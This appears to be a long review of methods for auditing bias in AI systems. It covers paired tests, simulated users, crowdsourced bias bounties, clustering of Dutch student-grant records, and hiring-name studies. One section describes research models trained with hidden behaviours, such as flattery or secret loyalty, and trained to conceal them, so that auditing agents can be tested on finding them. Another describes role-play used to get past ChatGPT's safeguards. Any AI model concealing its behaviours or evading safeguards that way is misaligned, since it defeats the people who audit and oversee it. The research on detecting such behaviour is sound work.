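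Wang and colleagues stress that every model had at least one arrangement in which discussion preserved or widened the gap, but the evidence for differences between arrangements is weak. Mistral's gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across the four arrangements before discussion, when the arrangement couldn't yet have had any effect, so differences of that size are noise. Averaged over all 20 teams, the gap was 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion. Discussion seems to have left the bias more or less unchanged, which is still a failure if it was expected to help. One team that combined five different models did reduce its gap, from 0.044 to 0.017, but the researchers ran it only three times.

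The researchers tried telling the final model to ignore race and, separately, removing race from the text it read. Neither changed any team's gap by more than about 0.02. The other members' urgency scores already reflected the patient's race. Asking every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing race from every member's text eliminated the gap by design and reduced accuracy only slightly, but real records may contain proxies for race that this would not remove.

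The researchers argue that more urgent care for Black patients is a problem, even if it sounds helpful, because it takes limited staff time from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the gap, because each model was about equally accurate on the Black and white versions.

The test for sex bias used 118 cases and one model. Neither the model alone nor the team's final decisions showed a gap, but in the hub arrangement, a gap in who should get a scan appeared during the discussion. The first round of discussion changed this gap in ten cases, each time in men's favour. The researchers call this finding exploratory. It might help a developer understand the system, but it matters less in an audit of outcomes, since the final decisions showed no gap.

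Auditors can test a team of models with an ordinary paired test if they run the whole system once for each version and compare the final decisions. Testing each model separately or reading one patient's record isn't enough. In a further run, two of the models had to explain their answers. They wrote 1,983 explanations for pairs in which the final decisions differed by race, and none mentioned race.

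### Replaying real conversations

Test cases written by an auditor may not resemble what people really ask. A company with records of real use can replay those instead. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later conversations. The researchers removed personal information, sent each prompt again as if the user had a different name, and compared the answers.

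The method replays only the first message of each conversation. If the chatbot's first answer changes, a real user might have replied differently, so the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer fit. The method therefore can't show how bias develops over a long exchange.

As in any paired test of a language model, the researchers had to separate bias from noise. Suppose a chatbot suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the user with a woman's name will get teaching and the user with a man's name will get engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero for this unbiased chatbot.

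A language model judged the pairs. At first it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. The researchers then hid which answer had gone to which group and made the model infer it, which reduced the false alarms. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of human raters on gender stereotypes, but less well on racial ones.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random prompts for the models tested, but it was higher for open-ended requests. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every type of task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. An overall rate would have hidden the problem with stories, so auditors who replay conversations should sort them by task first.

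Only the company had the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the exact test. They can apply the same method to public collections of chatbot prompts, and Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for imitating how ChatGPT handles stored names. But like other name-swapping tests, replay misses bias triggered by clues besides names, such as the user's dialect.

### Simulated accounts on a live platform

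Replay doesn't work for a social media feed, because what the platform shows next depends on how the user reacted to earlier posts. Auditors can instead create accounts and let them build a history. Most earlier audits of this kind used scripts that followed simple rules. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to control 1,120 accounts on X just after the 2024 US presidential election.

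The researchers began by writing 14 personas. They drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and home city mostly from census figures, and assigned it one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. A persona might be a young progressive woman in a large city. They then put the persona's description into a fixed prompt for GPT-4o, which controlled how the account behaved.

Each persona controlled 80 accounts, which the researchers divided at random into four groups of 20. In one group, the details given to X matched the persona. Each of the other groups changed one detail that X could see or infer: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. The prompt stayed the same, so an account that told X its user was 55 could still behave like a 25-year-old. Any consistent difference from the first group would then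 come from X's response to the displayed age.

GPT-4o first chose which accounts to follow from X's suggestions. For the next 24 days, each account had eight sessions a day, each lasting about ten minutes. Half the sessions used the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects, and half used the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers added delays and created the accounts at staggered times to avoid detection. X still locked some accounts, so the researchers automated their recovery.

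The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. Software classified each post as toxic, political or polarising, and the researchers checked their classifier for political and polarising posts against 200 that they had labelled by hand. They then compared how common each type was in the two feeds:

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
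|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −1% | −17% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4% of what the accounts saw. Chance could explain the overall fall in left-leaning posts and the two smallest changes for the separate political groups. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of reordering posts.

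The results for age, gender and location are less clear. Averaged over all personas, only two of 18 effects were significant by the usual standard. Accounts that displayed an older age saw more toxic posts, and accounts in more urban places saw fewer polarising ones. Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, some positive and some negative. That is about twice as many as chance would produce. In joint tests, the displayed details also appeared to have some effect on every type of content.

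Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to demographic details differently for different kinds of user, so the effects cancel out in the average. That seems plausible, but with 20 accounts per group they can't reliably say which users are affected, and they describe this part as exploratory. The accounts were also new, and X may rely more on a displayed age or location when an account has little history.

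Other audits have had similar limits. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, gave each simulated teenager a single interest, although real teenagers have several. A platform may also ignore what simulated users do. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their simulated accounts. The data suggested that in some scenarios the recommendation system may not have counted the accounts' likes and follows. Without that check, the researchers could have concluded that liking a video has little effect on what TikTok recommends. Auditors should make the same request wherever the law allows it.

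### Whether simulated users behave like people

Morosini and colleagues argue that their accounts only needed to behave consistently within each persona and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds, not to imitate people perfectly. This is a fair defence for a study of how a platform responds to a displayed age, but it wouldn't justify using simulated users to estimate how well a system serves real older people, who may also write and behave differently.

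*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o customer service agent to carry out tasks such as changing an order. The researchers had chosen 18 tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American English. Among people in these two groups aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants.

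An auditor who used only the simulated customers would have reported one success rate and missed an 11-point gap. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They didn't vary dialect separately from race, so they can't say exactly what caused the gap. Similar averages also hid errors on individual tasks. At each level of difficulty, success rates with real and simulated customers differed by about 12 points on average even for speakers of Standard American English, and by 20 points for speakers of African American English.

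The choice of simulator also affects the results. On a larger set of tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too similar to one another. They rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. Uniformity is probably the worse fault for a bias audit, which looks for differences between users.

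A simulated user can also turn into a different person partway through a test. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the first coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the second speaks in general terms. A difference in user satisfaction could then come from the change in the user rather than from the coaches. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that deliberately changing one trait in a persona's description can also shift others that the researcher meant to hold fixed. The audit of X largely avoided this second problem by keeping the persona's description the same and changing only the information available to the platform.

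To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the test couldn't have changed, such as their race, and compare the answers between the two conditions:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |share in condition 1 − share in condition 2|

Suppose 50% of the simulated users who met the first coach say they played sport at school, and 30% of those who met the second say so. The total variation distance between the two groups' answers is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Real people's school years don't depend on which coach they meet, so the simulated groups now differ in background as well as in coach. A small sample will give a distance above zero by chance, so the auditor should also compare two groups that met the same coach.

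If the groups have drifted, the auditor can add the missing details to the persona and use the same details in both conditions. Lin and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the drift when the details were relevant to the test, such as exercise habits for a health coach. Less relevant details had mixed effects and sometimes increased the drift.

These checks show whether simulated users are consistent, but only a comparison with people can show whether they are realistic. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, suggest giving a person and a simulated user the same role and task, recording every step, and working out why their choices differ. The cause may be the model, a vague description or the person's own interpretation of the role. One such comparison can help find faults, but validating a simulator requires many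 real users. An auditor who has them could follow *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which sorts real and simulated behaviour into types and compares how common each type is. A bias audit should make this comparison separately for each group, because a simulator can match the average user but misrepresent the people the audit is meant to protect.

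## Searching for biases nobody has named in advance

A paired test checks only the detail the auditor chose to change. To look for biases that nobody suspects, auditors can ask experts to write revealing scenarios, recruit many ordinary users, use software to sort real records into groups with unusual outcomes, or have an AI agent question the system. All four methods produce leads that still need testing.

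### Scenarios that experts write

Chatbots often give guarded answers to direct questions about race or sex. In *Tales from the Wild West*, a 2024 workshop paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Robinson, Turri and colleagues tried to get around this with a role-playing game. They told ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, to play Jett, a friendly cowboy on an invented ranch in Arizona, and then asked who various people were, giving only a first name.

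The researchers started without a fixed plan. In early games, ChatGPT often recognised people with Hispanic names and gave them jobs on the ranch. It often didn't recognise people with other names, or placed them in town. By trial and error, the researchers found that a scenario worked best when ChatGPT had information about only part of it. ChatGPT had information about Arizona but none about the ranch, so it had to fill the gaps with its own associations.

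They then fixed the scenario and ran it ten times with 16 names, four for each combination of sex and Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin. ChatGPT gave each person a job and two personality traits. All nine mechanics were men, and five of the six librarians were non-Hispanic. Some characters on the ranch were owners' wives or daughters, but none was an owner's husband or son. An ordinary hiring test, which records only who passes, would miss stereotypes like these.

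The numbers are small, though. If origin made no difference, at least five of six librarians would still be in the same group about one time in five. Nine mechanics would all be the same sex by chance only about one time in 250, but ChatGPT named 60 different jobs, and a few of those will look lopsided by chance.

When the researchers asked for jobs and traits without the story, ChatGPT made Eduardo a software engineer and Alejandra a human rights lawyer. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the scenario gets past the safeguards. That may be partly true, but the story is set on a ranch, where few software engineers work, so some of the change must come from the setting. Someone auditing a deployed tool should set the scenarios in the field where the tool is used, with help from people who know that field.

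### Searches by ordinary users

Experts can miss harms they have never experienced. Companies give this as one reason for involving users, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. Some companies run bias bounties, contests in which the public looks for biases in a product. Twitter held one in 2021 for its image-cropping software.

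In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues describe a three-week contest with cash prizes, open to all students and staff at an American university in 2023. The 52 participants submitted 75 prompts, each with a screenshot of a biased answer and an explanation. The prompts covered eight kinds of bias, including some that audits rarely test. One chatbot wrote ten love stories without a single gay couple. Another assumed that people who spoke a dialect lived in smaller homes than people who spoke the standard language.

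A screenshot shows only one answer, so the researchers later ran 66 of the prompts 20 times each on nine models. They counted 53 (80%) as reproducible, but their standard was lenient. If a prompt asked for a story or other free text, one biased answer from any of the nine models was enough. If it offered two options, at least one model had to choose the same option more than 70% of the time. A model choosing at random would do that in about 4% of tests, so if all nine models chose at random, a prompt would still pass about a third of the time.

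The test also counted a consistent answer in either direction as bias. One prompt said that the doctor yelled at the nurse because "he" was late, and asked who was late. A model that always answered "the nurse" would count as biased, even though people usually yell at whoever is late.

In the largest recent project, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, rather than the crowd, to search for biases. The researchers took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity or political views, which made 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices, such as filling in the census online or on paper. It then played 20 invented people from each group and made the choice for each of them. The researchers kept a scenario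 if the groups' choices differed significantly, which left 506.

Some patterns recurred in unrelated scenarios. For instance, non-binary characters tended to choose whichever option gave them more privacy. The model was playing members of a group, so these results apply most directly to simulations and to assistants that act for a user.

Some of the 506 are probably due to chance. If a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could write a new one up to three times, and the researchers didn't adjust for the extra attempts. With four tries at the 5% level, a pairing with no real bias has up to a 19% chance of producing a "significant" gap. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 90% of the 306 cases the researchers re-ran, but these reruns used the same invented people. If the 20 non-binary characters happened to have shy personalities, for example, every model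 would make them choose privacy.

To decide which cases deserved attention, 500 Americans compared pairs of the 306 cases and chose the one that more urgently needed a review. When several people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Their combined choices were more informative, placing 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 expected from random choices. People prioritized cases with high stakes and cases in which everyone in a group behaved identically. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political views.

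People also tended to let a stereotype pass if they believed it. In one scenario, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. If one reviewer in ten belongs to the insulted group and only those reviewers recognise the insult, the majority will clear the system. Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the affected groups and recording dissenting views alongside the ranking.

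### Clustering records without group labels

Clustering software looks for groups in real decision records without the auditor having to specify which traits matter. It is most useful when the auditor has no data on race or origin, which is common in Europe because privacy law restricts collecting such data.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried it on a case where they already knew the answer. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a formula to pick out students who might be falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The formula gave points for age and distance from the parents' address, then multiplied them by a factor for type of education. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk. A 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents usually got 65 points, which became 78 in the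 lowest level of vocational education (a factor of 1.2) and 52 at university (a factor of 0.8).

The formula didn't use students' origin, but it contributed to discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. An earlier audit had measured the disparity using national statistics on origin. Holstege's team asked whether clustering would have identified the same students without those statistics.

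They used records of 248,649 students from 2014 and left out those for whom the formula had given no risk level, which left 214,599. They set aside 20% of these records for testing and formed the clusters from the rest, as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the outcome varies most. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "high risk", this is the cluster where the share of high-risk students is closest to half.
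3. Split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance end up together.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough, then return to step 2 until no cluster can be split further.

The procedure produced three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical student | At university, far from parents | In higher professional education | In vocational education, near parents |
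| Classed as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The researchers then assigned each of the 42,920 students they had set aside to the nearest cluster, and compared the share of high-risk students inside each cluster with the share outside it. Because they ran three tests, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% p-value threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 1.7%. In cluster 3, the formula classed 49.5% of students as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. Cluster 2 differed from the rest by only 2 percentage points, but its p-value was also well below the threshold. With this many students, almost any gap is statistically significant, so the auditor has to judge whether it is big enough to matter.

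The last row of the table had to come from outside the records, so the national statistics office supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The researchers then averaged these shares for each cluster, weighting them by the number of students with each combination. When they repeated the analysis on 2019 records, they found two clusters. In one, the formula classed 46% of students as high risk, and an estimated 36% of students had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

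Without the statistics on origin, an auditor would have seen only that vocational students who lived near their parents were often classed as high risk. To recognize a possible bias by origin, someone would have had to know or suspect which backgrounds were common among those students. A cluster is also a poor substitute for the group itself, since only about a third of the students with a non-European background were in cluster 3, by the table's estimates.

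People also have to decide whether the difference is justified. EU law permits a neutral rule that affects groups unequally if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Clustering can't determine whether a rule meets that test. It also couldn't show whether the high-risk students had broken the rules more often, because DUO had investigated only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the clusters as a starting point for experts.

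The example was also easy, because the software sorted students by the same three characteristics the formula used. To some extent, the clusters just describe the formula. Anyone who could read the formula would have known that vocational students living near home scored high. Clustering should be more useful when the model is too complicated to read, but this study doesn't test that.

### AI agents that propose and test biases

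A language model can also suggest what to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for hiring, loans and university admissions. They showed a language model 30 varied applications for each task and asked which details might influence a decision. For each suggestion, the software wrote versions of many applications with and without the detail, then compared the tested system's decisions. It tried each suggestion on a small sample first, then dropped the unpromising ones and doubled the sample for the rest at each stage.

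The researchers ran this search on seven models, most of them from 2025. The search found the same preferences by race and gender that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, which the earlier work hadn't covered. The effects on hiring were typically 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

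The software reports details that shift decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. Speaking Spanish, for example, may be a real qualification for some jobs, so a person has to review the list. But because the researchers were looking for hidden influences, the software discards a detail if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the decisions that the detail changes. It therefore reported Spanish ability for only one of the seven models. A bias audit should switch this filter off, since an applicant denied a loan over religion is harmed just as much when the model cites religion as a reason.

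Other agents interview a model, form a theory about it and ask further questions. This suits chatbots, which may show a bias only on certain topics.

### Testing the searchers with planted biases

If an agent finds nothing, either the system has no serious bias or the agent missed one. To find out how often agents miss things, researchers train a known behaviour into a model and see whether an agent can identify it. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study.

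For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent did much better when it had a tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts.

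Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted narrower preferences in a small model, for owls and for the soft drink Fanta. They tried to find these with the AuditBench agent and with another agent, Petri, which they had instructed to look for preferences. They then amplified the bias by training an add-on to make the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every change, so it mainly copied the strongest.

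| Planted behaviour | Agent | Sessions that found it | With the extra tool or amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hidden behaviours | AuditBench | 35.5% | 58.0% |
| Preference for owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Preference for owls | AuditBench | 13% | 30% |
| Preference for Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Preference for Fanta | AuditBench | 17% | 67% |

Amplification needs access to the suspect model's output probabilities and to the model it was trained from, which outside auditors rarely have. The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With its best tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in more than 80% of sessions when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, which is probably closer to how real models pick up biases.

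Few of these behaviours resemble discrimination. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied closer examples in 163 medical models. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients. The agent was told that it was examining a medical model that might be biased, and it started with ten sample answers. A judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5, so the study gives no detection rate. Scores were highest for biases involving race and lowest for those involving age.

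The likely reason is that it could read the models' reasoning. When the models gave a biased answer, they cited the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. Real hiring models may rarely mention the attribute that biases them, as with age here, since the explanations from those that Karvonen and Marks tested showed no sign of bias.

The agent also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, although its instructions encouraged it to use most of them. In one case, an interpretability tool produced an answer about lithium, a drug that wasn't in the patient's record. The agent then looked for a bias about bipolar disorder and never tested for the real bias, which was about age. If an agent like this finds no bias, that is weak evidence that a system is fair.

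### What each kind of searcher finds

An automated test can detect a 3-point shift across 2,000 loan applications that no one would notice by reading them. Ordinary users notice insults and omissions, such as the missing gay couples, that don't show up as a difference in pass rates. Experts can design a setting that brings out a stereotype and tell whether a difference might be lawful or relevant to the job. Clustering analyzes real people's outcomes, so it can find a disadvantaged combination of ordinary details that nobody would have thought to put in a prompt.

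These comparisons come from separate studies of different systems. Guo and colleagues found that experts and non-experts both used role play, while experts relied more on technical tricks and non-experts on personal knowledge. But they drew the experts' strategies from published papers and the non-experts' from nine interviews. Nobody seems to have compared experts, a crowd and an AI agent searching the same system, so the best way to divide an audit's budget among them is unknown. Models with planted biases would suit that comparison, because the researchers would know what there was to find.

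### Confirming a lead on fresh cases

Suppose an auditor sorts 2,000 people into 20 groups of 100, and the system's true flag rate is 20% for every group. The recorded rates will still vary by chance, and the group with the highest rate will typically be at about 27%. Because the auditor picked that group for its high rate, testing it on the same records would overstate the evidence of bias. Among 100 new people with the same characteristics, the rate would probably be close to 20%.

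Holstege and colleagues showed that a search can find apparent bias where none exists. In simulated data without bias, their clusters differed substantially on the data used to form them, but the differences disappeared on held-out data. The search also tends to exaggerate real biases, so auditors should measure the size of a gap only on held-out data.

With historical data, this means setting some records aside before the search begins, as the Dutch team did. *BiasScope* (2026) applies the same principle to models that judge other models' answers. Its software proposes biases using one dataset and accepts them only if they hold up on another. With prompts, the auditor needs new cases, because re-running the old ones shows that the system is consistent but not that the bias extends beyond those examples. For the crowd-audited atlas, that would mean inventing new people as well as trying new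 models.

The auditor should write down the groups, the measure and the expected direction, then run an ordinary paired test. If 10% of pairs get different answers, the auditor needs about 870 new pairs for an 80% chance of confirming a 3-point gap. An auditor testing ten leads should apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the number to about 1,480 pairs per lead. Having people discard irrelevant leads first therefore reduces the number of pairs needed.

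## Which findings repeat across systems

A gap that appears again on fresh cases is real for the audited system, but another system may not have it, or may have the reverse gap. Auditors can't test for everything, so it helps to know which findings repeat across systems.

### A standard for a reliable finding

A finding is reliable if it has the same direction in most models, holds when the prompt is reworded, appears in the work of independent teams, and is large enough to change what happens to people. Few of the findings below meet all four conditions.

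It matters which group is worse off, because some common measures show a gap even when there is none. Researchers often report the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, which can never be negative. If a speech recogniser gets 18% of words wrong for each of four accents, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the measured difference between best and worst will average about 2 points, although the true difference is zero. A gap that repeats across models may be only noise if the worst-served group changes from model to model.

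The same bias in 13 models is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be, because many models are trained on much the same text and some are built from others. Agreement among separate teams rules out more explanations, because teams tend to choose different names, cases and tasks.

A large enough test can detect even very small gaps. If the answers differ in 5% of 24,000 pairs, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 percentage points. That is four applicants in a thousand, and whether it matters depends on how many applicants pass.

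### Names in hiring tests

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same paired test to 14 language models from eight providers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview. For 13 of the models, the researchers also compared men's and women's names, using 48,048 pairs.

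GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points economists found in the field experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications. All 13 later models leaned towards Black candidates. The gap was statistically significant for nine of them, and for seven after a correction for the number of models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

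GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, and the other two showed no gap. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
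| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 points | −0.03 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 points (not significant) | +0.11 points (not significant) |

The average gap does not show how often a name changed the answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, with only the white candidate passing in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. With Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the answer in 15% of pairs, and the size of the gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 the white one. With Gemma 4, it changed the answer in only 2.3% of pairs, about 350 favouring the Black candidate and 190 the white one. When a name did change the answer, Gemma 4 favoured the Black candidate in a larger share of cases than Llama did. Llama has the bigger gap because names changed its answers far more often, which should also worry an employer.

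Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a change between generations of models, probably due to the later training in which developers correct a model's behaviour. They didn't test that explanation, and their comparison includes only one older model, GPT-3.5. That model's results also vary between studies, since Gaebler and colleagues found that it slightly favoured women and non-white candidates in the Texas teaching applications. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different tasks. Gaebler's team had it rate long applications from teachers, while Gao's had it give one-word verdicts on short profiles for entry-level jobs. A model's release date alone therefore can't explain the direction of its bias.

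Gao and colleagues also suggest that one mechanism shifted both the racial and gender gaps, since the model that favoured white candidates also favoured men. Claude 3 Haiku fits this explanation poorly because it had the largest gender gap of any model but no clear racial gap.

Three separate teams have now found that recent chat models tend to favour Black candidates and women when given American résumés and asked to decide whom to interview or hire. This supports the direction of Gao and colleagues' results more than the size. The models' answers might change in a real tool, since Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt and switched off the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering. Karvonen and Marks found that an employer's description or an instruction to reason could change a racial gap considerably.

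### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Much of the public concern about AI and names comes from older studies with opposite results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related content get similar lists. A screening tool can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job advertisement.

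Wilson and Caliskan put names at the top of 554 public résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job, they took the 10% of résumés that matched best and checked whether every group was equally represented. They did this with three models, which gave 27 tests across the nine occupations. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests.

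These percentages count how often a gap was statistically significant, so they can't be compared with Gao's percentage points. The 27 tests are also far from independent, because all three models descend from Mistral 7B and one was trained from another.

Several differences from Gao's study could explain the reversal. Developers train chat models to respond to people, which may include correcting for bias, but train embedding models mainly to match texts. Ranking forces a choice among candidates, while a yes-or-no question allows all of them to pass. The embedding models also date from 2024 or earlier.

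But Wilson and Caliskan reversed the result themselves without changing any of these. In the main test, they used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When they used equally common white names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models seem to have responded largely to how common a name was.

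Names matched for how common they are work better for testing whether a model responds to race itself. But distinctively Black names are less common in real applications, so a tool that prefers common names would disadvantage Black applicants, whatever the reason for that preference. An auditor estimating harm should therefore use names as common as those of the deployer's real applicants.

Wilson and Caliskan also cut the résumés down to a name and a job title. The share of tests favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the preference for women's names also grew. Résumé length is therefore another feature that audits should copy from real use.

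Name tests and records of real applicants can also disagree without either being wrong. The pymetrics models put Black applicants at a disadvantage in some positions, but they scored applicants on their performance in games, not on their names. The results from Gao and colleagues therefore don't show that tools of this kind favour Black applicants.

### Medical decisions

Race labels in medical cases have shifted model decisions in a similar direction to that seen in the recent hiring tests. In the emergency-department study of model teams, all five models leaned towards more urgent care for Black patients even when working alone. But the finding comes from one research team and one database, which is too little evidence to predict how a model would handle other decisions, such as referrals or pain relief, at another hospital. Auditors of medical tools should therefore test the particular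 decision the tool makes.

### Accents in recorded speech

There is stronger evidence that voice systems transcribe accented speech incorrectly than that they transcribe it correctly but give the speaker a worse answer.

The pattern is clearest across languages. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four models on transcribing short recordings and measured their word accuracy, which can fall below zero because words the model inserts count as errors. Qwen scored 77% in English and −49% in Telugu, an Indian language. Gemma scored 63% and −24%, and Phi scored 12% and −113%. Gemini was by far the best overall, at 72% across the languages.

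Transcription can fail for odd reasons, even in English. In longer readings, Gemma transcribed 19.2% of the English samples as Russian after the phrase "Saint Petersburg" appeared in a Dostoevsky novel. An auditor who saw only the average might have attributed the errors to the speakers' accents.

Within one language, the gaps are smaller and less consistent. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognisers for British banking assistants on four groups of speakers. One version of Nvidia's Nemotron got 17.4% of words wrong for both Scottish and southern English speakers, and 19.7% for people with other British accents. Qwen3-ASR, when it processed speech in chunks, got 22.2% wrong for Scottish speakers, 9.4 points more than for its best group. A Cohere model had a gap of only 1.6 points. Some of the smaller gaps could be noise, but a Scottish customer could be understood as well as other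 customers or much less well, depending on the bank's model.

Extra training narrowed the gap for two of the models, from 2.3 points to 1.5 for Nemotron and from 2.7 to 1.7 for Parakeet, without making either less accurate overall. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of translation from spoken English into Nigerian languages, also found that adapting a recogniser to Nigerian speech helped, and generally with British accents too. Before this adaptation, the strongest systems that first transcribe and then translate usually did better with British than Nigerian accents, except for Yorùbá, where they did notably worse with the British accent.

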